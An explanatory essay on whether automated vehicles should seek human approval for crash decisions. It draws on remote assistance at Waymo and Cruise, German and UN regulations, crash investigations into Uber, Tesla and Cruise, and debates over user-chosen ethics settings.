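A driverless taxi has no driver to ask, so it may ask a remote assistant. In a 2024 account, Waymo compared its remote assistance to phoning a friend. If cones make it unclear which lane is closed, for example, the car can send a question with its camera images, and the assistant can answer or suggest a path. Waymo's software uses the answer as one more piece of information. It stays in control of the car and does not have to follow the suggestion.

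Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its taxi service, told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles. A session was open for 2 to 4 per cent of the time the cars were on the road, and staff answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds. A car stopped at roadworks can easily wait three seconds, but that is more than three times the 0.93 seconds available in the street case.

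The connection takes up some of the available time. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote operations at self-driving car companies, that the typical one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Sending the pictures and returning an answer would therefore take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. In the street case, that would leave about half a second for an assistant to understand the question and reply, even if the assistant was already waiting for it. Most cars have no assistant waiting, since Waymo reported about 70 on duty at any moment for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars.

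When remote assistants were slow to answer during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before they cross. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and that the sudden rise in requests had created a backlog. Its remedy was to give the software more information about power cuts so that the cars could cross more decisively and, in practice, ask less often.

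A stopped car can usually wait safely for an answer, though it can block an ambulance or a junction. It cannot wait like this while moving, and Waymo does not present its assistants as a way to avoid collisions. In the Santa Monica crash, the car braked for the child without human input.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law makes human approval a formal step. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed Level 4 vehicles to drive without a driver in operating areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve particular manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

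Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. The Act then sets out several steps:

1. The car puts itself into a minimal risk condition, which means that it stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and supplies the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor releases a manoeuvre if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
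4. The car checks the manoeuvre for itself, and refuses it if it would endanger anybody on or near the road.

The Act sets no deadline for the supervisor's decision. A deadline is hardly necessary, because the car has already stopped when it asks for one, and it stays where it is if no answer comes. Once the car has entered the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact any passengers without delay.

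The Act has a separate rule for unavoidable harm, which gives the supervisor no role. The vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If some damage is unavoidable and the alternatives affect different legal interests, such as property and life, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

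In the street case, this rule would stop the car from sparing the pedestrian on the grounds that she is younger than the cyclist. It would not settle whether the car should swerve, since both are people and the Act has no other rule for choosing between them. Asking a supervisor would not help, because a supervisor is not allowed to approve a manoeuvre that endangers traffic, and the car would have to refuse it even if the supervisor did.

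### New rules for cars that drive themselves

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorway-like roads, but the UN has now drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems. The World Forum approved it in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first global regulation of its kind. It is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months. It could therefore be adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

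Regulation 157 sets fixed numbers of seconds, whereas the draft relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a clarification that SAE has proposed to the accompanying guidance. Under SAE's wording, systems with a fallback user (a person who takes over when asked) and systems without one must both aim to stop in a safe and legal place once they leave the conditions they can handle. A car that can ask a person would therefore still need to be able to stop without an answer.

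GlobalAutoRegs reports that a mandatory Chinese national standard, published on 30 July 2026, also requires Level 3 cars to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. The standard applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later.

Few private buyers can get a car that these takeover rules cover. According to S&P Global, BMW and Mercedes-Benz have been retreating from Level 3. In December 2025, the Chinese government approved its first two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for limited use on certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing. General Motors has announced an eyes-off system for 2028.

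### Slow decisions and urgent ones

The table compares these designs, starting with the most urgent.

| Situation | Whom the car asks | Time allowed | What silence leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking (Regulation 152) | Nobody; the driver gets a warning | 0.8 s before braking, or less | The car brakes |
| Imminent collision at Level 3 (Regulation 157) | Nobody; the driver gets a signal | None | The car brakes, or swerves if that is at least as safe |
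| Level 3 system reaching its limits (Regulation 157) | The driver, to take over | At least 10 s, except after a severe failure | The car stops |
| System-initiated lane change (Regulation 171, 01 series) | Nobody; the driver gets notice | Enough to react | The car changes lanes if she seems to be watching |
| Driver-confirmed lane change (Regulation 171) | The driver | "Sufficient", with no figure | The car stays in its lane |
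| Blocked route (German law) | The technical supervisor | No limit | The car stays stopped |

None of these designs waits for approval when a collision is imminent. A car waits only when it is already doing something it can safely continue, such as following a lorry or standing at the roadside. The transition demand also fits this pattern, because the system keeps driving while it waits and can stop by itself if nobody takes over.

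But cars don't always ask for approval when there is time. Overtaking on a motorway can usually wait half a minute, yet regulators have dropped the requirement for approval. Waymo's cars were standing still when they asked for confirmation, yet the company responded to its backlog by making them less dependent on it. Convenience and staff costs seem to matter as well as time. The designs are therefore much stronger evidence that urgent decisions go to the machine than that slow decisions go to a person.

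## What happened in crashes where a person was expected to step in?

Current rules leave emergency braking to the machine. In 2018, Uber was testing cars whose software withheld braking in the most urgent situations and relied on the person in the driver's seat instead. One of these cars killed a pedestrian, and investigators used its recordings to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash in detail.

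### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crossing. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system was approaching at about 72 km/h, the speed limit. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The road was dry and lit by street lights.

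The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was already slowing slightly near the end because it was going to turn right at the next junction.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | No predicted path |
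| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Would stay where it was |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Would stay where it was |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Would stay where it was |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer around it |
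| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the SUV's path, with no room left to steer around; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Suppression ended; alert sounded; gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Bicycle | The operator began to steer |

The radar first detected Herzberg in plenty of time, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

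These faults used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds. During that time there was no reason for the car to consult anyone, because its software had not identified a danger. If it had, the car could have braked without asking anyone, since the SUV needed only about two seconds to stop.

### One second without braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. When it detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over.

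If the danger was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision, and braked if it could. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the car only began to slow gently as it approached Herzberg.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because of false alarms, which are common in experimental systems and could make a car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with not braking when a crash was unavoidable.

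The software set aside a second for the operator to act but did not signal that the second had begun, so the arrangement fits none of the usual meanings of permission. She was supposed to notice the hazard herself and got an alert only when 0.2 seconds remained, less time than most people need to press a button.

An alert at the start of the suppression might also have come too late. About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was switching off. That was a single, less urgent event, but another three-second delay would have been too long to prevent the crash.

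### How much did the suppression cost?

At 70 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s², the software's limit, has to start 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. The software recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds, which was already too late at that rate. But Tempe police found that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road, so it could have started as late as 1.1 seconds before impact. In theory, the SUV could still have stopped when the suppression began, with about a tenth of a second to spare. Brakes take longer than that to build up force, so a collision would still have been likely, though at a much lower speed.

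Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the software would have needed more than a second to reach full braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. If it had braked at once within both of its limits, it would have hit her at around 50 km/h instead of 63. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 35 km/h. These rough estimates suggest that the impact would still have been very dangerous if Uber had removed only the suppression.

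They also leave out Herzberg's own movement. If the car had slowed down, it would have arrived later, and she might have been out of its way by then. Volvo's simulations show how much this can matter. The SUV came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

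Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own warning and braking system switched on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions the SUV slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a test track with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The warning alone would have come too late for an operator who took three seconds to respond, but the system would have braked without any action from the operator.

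### Could the operator have prevented it?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The range is wide because the SUV was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected her, and drivers in a curve rarely look beyond their own lanes. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road ahead was straight and Herzberg was entering the lane next to the SUV's.

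The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five, so she looked up with roughly one second left. She began to steer just before the SUV hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. It then gave both jobs to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures and do worse when failures are rare. The test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

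The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Prosecutors had already decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a different design:

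- The software brakes as soon as it detects an emergency, even if it can only reduce the impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stays on.
- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere.
- Two people ride in the car, and a camera alerts the one in the driver's seat if she looks away for several seconds.

Uber ran the September 2018 version of its software on a simulation of the crash. The software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but Uber's engineers already knew what it had to detect. Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. It was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

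### How long could Tesla drivers see the danger?

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2 systems. The American regulator NHTSA has studied hundreds of crashes involving them. In most of the frontal crashes it could time, the driver had much longer than a second to react.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. Few drivers could have taken over in the time left after Autopilot stopped, because drivers in simulators need more than two seconds on average to do so.

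Eight seconds before impact, a car still has time to ask its driver a question. At 110 km/h, it can stop with gentle braking of 3 m/s² if it starts 5.1 seconds before it would hit, which leaves almost three seconds for the driver to say yes or no. But a car that recognised a parked fire engine that early would have no reason to ask. In most of the 16 crashes, the collision warning sounded only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of them.

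NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) later analyzed a larger set of 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
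| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Only the eight crashes in the last row resemble the street case, where a pedestrian appears 1.8 seconds ahead. The sample isn't representative of emergencies in general because it excludes every case in which the driver or the car avoided the crash. An attentive driver is more likely to avoid a hazard visible for ten seconds than one visible for one second, so the remaining crashes are probably better evidence of inattention than of how suddenly hazards appear.

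The drivers' responses fit that reading, since in 82 per cent of 135 crashes with usable data they either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Tesla's checks on drivers would not have revealed the problem. In the 11 emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, every driver had hands on the wheel, yet none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen these checks.

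NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by nudging the wheel, while the car continued to control its speed. The driver apparently didn't know they were now responsible for steering, and in 43 of these cases the car crashed within five seconds.

### When the car does not know it needs help

More recent investigations concern FSD, which also works on city streets. In March 2026 NHTSA widened an inquiry into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust to cover about 3.2 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.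 Tesla concluded that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that FSD was struggling or that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching off. Those intervals would show how much of the driver's available time passes before the alert.

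A driver may be asleep when an alert sounds. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that FSD was active.

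A driver who intervenes can also make things worse, because a system that always yields to the driver also yields when he is mistaken. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, accelerated to more than 110 km/h on a residential street, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that FSD was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

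### The Cruise robotaxi and the decision after the impact

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the taxi could not have predicted that the woman would land in front of it. The taxi's sensors detected the other car hitting her, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. No remote assistant could have answered a question in that time.

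The decision to move again was different because the car was standing still. Exponent attributes the move to the software failing to detect where the woman was, misjudging which part of the car had hit her, and being wrong about the car's own position. Cruise said the car was trying to pull out of the way of traffic. It did this automatically in response to a collision, without needing anyone's approval.

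Cruise's staff normally answered requests within three seconds, and waiting three more seconds at a standstill would have harmed the woman far less than being dragged did. Asking would have worked only if the assistant realised that she was under the car, and a live view of the road ahead might not have shown that. A recording of the previous few seconds would have been more useful because it would have shown her being thrown in front of the taxi.

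Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is dangerous when someone may be under the car. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a crash where someone might be underneath. Like the German rule for blocked routes, the change keeps the car still by default while somebody finds out whether it is safe to move.

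Asking a person would have suited this decision much better than the first one, but Cruise had left it to the software. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), who analysed the investigation reports, notes that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and then cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

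### A car that braked without asking

In Waymo's January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, as in Herzberg's, a pedestrian crossed the road where there was no crossing. The nine-year-old appeared from behind an SUV, far closer to the car than Herzberg had been. According to Waymo, its car slowed from 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before hitting her, whereas its model estimated that an attentive driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. By those figures, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy of the modelled driver's.

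Waymo's car in Santa Monica braked hard, even though it could not stop in time. Uber's 2018 software would have treated the same situation as an emergency and waited a second before braking. By the estimate given earlier, the Waymo car braked for only a little over half a second before impact, so with a one-second delay it would have hit the child at close to full speed.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, which its fast braking does not settle. If 27 km/h was too fast there, the mistake came before the child appeared, when the software had time to choose a lower speed and did not need to consult anybody.

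### Did any of these cars have to choose between victims?

The investigators described no crash in which a car could protect one person only by endangering another. In Tempe and Santa Monica, the car needed to brake for a pedestrian. The Teslas at emergency scenes needed to slow down for stationary vehicles, and the Cruise taxi needed to stay where it was after its first impact.

These crash reports are weak evidence about how often such dilemmas occur, because regulators chose most of the crashes on suspicion of a defect and the reports focus on what the car and driver failed to do. An investigator who finds that a driver never braked has little reason to ask who would have been hit if the car had swerved. The Cruise crash is closest to the street case, since a person appeared in the car's path with almost no time left, but the published findings don't mention anyone who would have been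 at risk if the car had swerved.

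## Can permission be given before the journey?

If nobody can give a considered answer in the second before a crash, the car's user could give permission earlier, perhaps when she buys the car or sets off. This removes the time limit, but she has to decide about situations she hasn't seen, and some of the people at risk will be outside the car.

### Millar's argument for asking the user

In his Robohub article, Jason Millar considers the tunnel case, in which a car must either hit a child or kill its occupant by swerving into a wall. He argues that neither outcome is the correct one, so a designer who picks one for every car picks arbitrarily. Reasonable occupants would also choose differently from one another. A very old driver might always give up her life for a child's, and a committed animal lover might choose the wall even for a deer. Because the occupant's own life is at stake, Millar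 thinks she should make the choice, just as a cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy. He thinks designers' technical ability to make the choice for her gives them no moral authority to do so.

Medicine offers a model for giving permission in advance. A dying patient can decide beforehand whether she wants doctors to try to restart her heart, because she won't be able to answer when it stops. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, applies the same idea to devices such as the implanted defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. Leaving it on carries out a decision to resuscitate the patient, and switching it off carries out the opposite decision. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy for whoever chose the setting, and he wants that person to be the patient. A crash setting chosen by a car's user would make the car that user's proxy in the same way.

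Millar thinks designers need not ask about everything. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (2016), he points out that once a patient has agreed to a course of treatment, a nurse can choose among drugs without asking again, but has to go back to the patient if the treatment changes. A car's user could similarly approve a general policy and leave the details to the car, but the car could not consult her again in an emergency that fell outside that policy.

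The medical comparison fits only one of the two choices in the tunnel case. A user who chooses the wall gives up her own life, much like a patient who refuses treatment, but a user who chooses to go straight decides that a child will die, and no patient has that kind of authority over a stranger. The comparison fits the street case even less well. Millar gives the choice to the occupant because her life is at stake, but in the street case the danger falls mainly on the pedestrian or the cyclist.

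### Whom do people want to decide?

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots, put the tunnel case to Robohub's readers with Millar's help. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports answers from 93 men and 20 women. Asked who should determine how the car responds, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent chose lawmakers and 12 per cent chose manufacturers or designers. Most participants (64 per cent) wanted the car to go straight on and kill the child, while 36 per cent wanted it to swerve and kill them. About half of each group found the question easy.

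Millar wrote in 2016 that 77 per cent of participants had denied engineers the moral authority to decide. That figure equals the combined share for passengers and lawmakers, two very different decision-makers. Passengers led lawmakers by about a dozen people, which could be due to chance. The participants were also mostly male readers of a robotics website who chose to take part. The poll is therefore some evidence that people don't want designers to decide alone, but very weak evidence that they want users to decide instead.

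### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe what a crash setting might look like. The three legal scholars, from the University of Bologna, imagine a dial with three positions:

- **Altruist:** the car sacrifices its own passengers to save people outside.
- **Impartial:** the car counts every life equally and minimises the number of deaths. It settles ties by a default rule or at random.
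- **Egoist:** the car sacrifices people outside to save its own passengers.

These positions are enough if the car knows who will die, but in a real crash it can only estimate probabilities. For this reason, Contissa and his co-authors also describe a continuous dial. The user gives her own life a weight x between 0 and 1, and the life of a person outside gets the remaining weight, 1 − x. Suppose swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only a pedestrian. The car then swerves if:

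x × P(passenger dies if the car swerves) < (1 − x) × P(pedestrian dies if it goes straight)

In their example, the user sets x at 0.6, so she values her own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. The car calculates 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, and swerves because that figure is lower. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, the second figure would fall to 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. When several people share a risk, the car multiplies the figure for that risk by the number of people.

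At a very selfish setting of x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its user a 10 per cent risk of death, since the user's weighted risk (0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095) is more than the pedestrian's (1 × 0.05 = 0.05). Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They also hold that a manufacturer whose dial permitted an illegal choice would be liable along with the user, a point they credit to Lin's *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014).

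Their main argument for the dial is legal. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms somebody else to escape serious danger to her own life. A programmer is not in danger, so he may have no such excuse for deciding who dies. With a dial, the person who makes the choice is also the person at risk, so the excuse may cover her. She might still have to pay compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for an egoist setting.

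But the dial would make no difference in the street case. It sets how much weight the car gives to passengers relative to people outside, and both the pedestrian and the cyclist are outside. In such cases, Contissa and colleagues have the car minimise expected deaths, whatever the setting. So by choosing a setting, a user neither permits nor forbids a swerve towards the cyclist.

### One setting for every car

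If users can choose their car's ethics setting, many will probably protect themselves. The ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that this would make everyone less safe, including the people who chose it, and that governments should impose a single setting. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes their proposed rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

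Pan (2022), in the presentation slides *Autonomous cars*, summarises a numerical example. Three people are travelling in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The occupants of one car must die. If both cars minimise harm, the person travelling alone dies, so each person's risk of dying is one in three. If both cars are selfish, either may lose, so an average of 1.5 people die and each person's risk is one in two.

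People might still end up with selfish cars. Suppose a driver called Johanna chooses her car's setting while everyone else chooses theirs. The table shows her risk of dying in this dilemma. The two cases where everyone has the same setting come from Gogoll and Müller's example. The other two are calculated here and assume that a harm-minimising car gives way only if it carries fewer people than the other car, and that the outcome is random if neither gives way.

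| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises harm | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna's car is selfish | 17% | 50% |

Whatever the others do, Johanna lowers her own risk by about 17 percentage points if she chooses the selfish setting. Everyone else has the same incentive, but if they all choose that setting, each faces a 50 per cent risk instead of the 33 per cent they would face if all cars minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Johanna alone chose the harm-minimising setting, her risk would rise to 67 per cent, so Gogoll and Müller look to the state for a solution.

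The argument works for people who don't know which seat they will be in. Someone who always drives alone would always die in this dilemma under the mandatory setting, but only half the time if every car were selfish, so she has a selfish reason to oppose the rule even if everyone else obeys it. The example also leaves out pedestrians, who have no setting to choose and would bear much of the risk from selfish cars.

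Bracanović rejects both approaches. He objects that a mandatory setting would take a life-or-death moral decision away from the individual, and that a majority vote would not make the rule right. He also compares a mandatory setting to a lottery in which doctors kill a healthy person at random so that their organs can save several patients. The lottery might save more people than it killed, but people would live in fear of it. The comparison seems overstated, because a mandatory setting would apply only when somebody was about to die anyway, whereas the lottery selects people who were in no danger.

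### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

Surveys suggest that people feel the conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys in the United States. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on the number of pedestrians saved. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, the choice in the tunnel case.

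Participants were less keen to own a car that minimised deaths. The third survey asked them to imagine riding with another person, such as a family member, and to rate how likely they were to buy each car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several crash policies. The policy of killing the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for a car to buy themselves.

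Regulation could in theory close this gap, as Gogoll and Müller propose, but participants did not like that either. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that a rule meant to save lives could therefore lead to more deaths if it delayed the spread of safer cars. They also warn that these attitudes came at the beginning of a public debate and might not last. Participants were paid 25 cents to rate imaginary cars, so their answers are a poor forecast of sales.

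Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, tested whether a choice of settings would make people more willing to buy a driverless car. They asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan about three policies: saving the most lives, saving the car's occupants and saving pedestrians. Before they heard about the policies, 74 per cent of British and 82 per cent of Japanese participants said they were likely to buy a driverless car. When every car had to have the same policy, the share was at most 47 per cent in Britain (for saving occupants) and 60 per cent in Japan (for saving pedestrians).

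About 77 per cent of the British group and 79 per cent of the Japanese group said they would buy a car with at least one of the three policies. Offering a choice of settings might therefore attract many buyers whom a single rule would put off. If driverless cars prevent most crashes, as participants were told to assume, those extra buyers could matter far more than how the cars behave in rare dilemmas. This is the best practical argument for a personal setting, though it rests on what people say they will buy in ten years' time.

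Participants in the two countries also disagreed about the rule itself. If all cars had to follow one policy, 55 per cent of British participants wanted it to save the most lives, while 55 per cent of Japanese participants wanted it to save pedestrians. A single international setting would go against the majority view in at least one of these samples.

### Is a setting informed consent?

A person can buy a car with a crash setting without consenting to what the setting does. The medical standard of consent that Millar uses requires understanding, a choice of options, freedom from undue pressure, and the chance to change one's mind. A crash setting meets these conditions better than an answer given in one second, but it meets none of them fully.

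Patients make decisions in advance without foreseeing every illness, and a user could likewise set the knob without foreseeing every crash. The rule behind the knob is also fairly easy to explain. At x = 0.6, the car puts her in danger only if the pedestrian's risk of death is more than one and a half times her own. The practical effect is harder to explain, because nobody has good figures on how often such dilemmas happen. The car's estimates will also be rough. If it puts the pedestrian's risk at 90 per cent when the true figure is 70, it may swerve and endanger her when, under her setting, it should have gone straight.

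The names of the options can also mislead a user. Suppose going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.8. A car that tries to protect whoever is worst off, an idea inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, swerves so that nobody faces more than a 60 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues find the second result counterintuitive. Both policies could be labelled "impartial", so a user who picked that option without an explanation would not know which policy she had approved.

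Her choice may also depend on whom she has in mind. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked participants to imagine a young family member who often rode in the car, the share who wanted the car to save its occupants rose from 23 to 57 per cent in Britain and from 16 to 40 per cent in Japan. When the family member was often a pedestrian, the share who wanted it to save pedestrians rose to 50 per cent in Britain and 74 per cent in Japan. People may reasonably give special weight to their families, so these answers are not necessarily confused. But one setting cannot suit a parent whose child rides in the car in the morning and walks home in the afternoon.

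The user can change her mind before any journey, which Contissa and colleagues see as an advantage of a dial over a car with a fixed policy. She can't change it in the last second before a crash. A patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw consent either, so this alone doesn't make the user's consent invalid.

Many people never open a settings menu, which is a bigger practical problem. If the car defaults to impartial mode and the user never changes it, the manufacturer has made the choice and she has only failed to object. The car could refuse to start until she chooses, but a person in a hurry may press whatever is quickest. Higher insurance premiums for an egoist setting would also put some pressure on her to avoid it, and would affect poorer drivers more than rich ones.

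### Who chooses in a taxi or a family car?

The proposals mostly assume a single user who owns the car. A robotaxi has a new passenger every half hour, and the company that runs it has its own interests and liabilities. The company could store a preference in each customer's account, but a customer booking a five-minute ride is unlikely to think hard about a stranger's death. If the company chose one policy for its whole fleet, a business would again be making the choice, and passengers could only accept it or travel some other way.

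Passengers sharing a car may want different settings. If one sets x at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average is 0.5, an impartial setting that neither chose. If the person who booked the car decides for both, the other passenger has not consented. An altruist setting is especially awkward, because a passenger who volunteers her own life also volunteers the life of the person next to her.

A child cannot consent. Contissa and colleagues suggest that users might change the setting when a child is on board, and that the egoist mode could cover family members. Doctors normally let parents decide for a young child but expect them to act in the child's interest. By that standard, a parent could hardly choose an altruist setting for a journey with her daughter, even if she were willing to die for a stranger herself. The interests of a child in front of the car count just as much, but that child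 has no parent choosing the setting for her.

### Can a user consent on a pedestrian's behalf?

A user's consent covers only the user. In Bracanović's example, a customer who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver as a means of getting it, which is acceptable because the driver has agreed to the job. But the customer cannot assume that the driver has also agreed to be run over so that the customer's car avoids hitting a truck. A user who chooses an egoist setting makes that assumption about every pedestrian.

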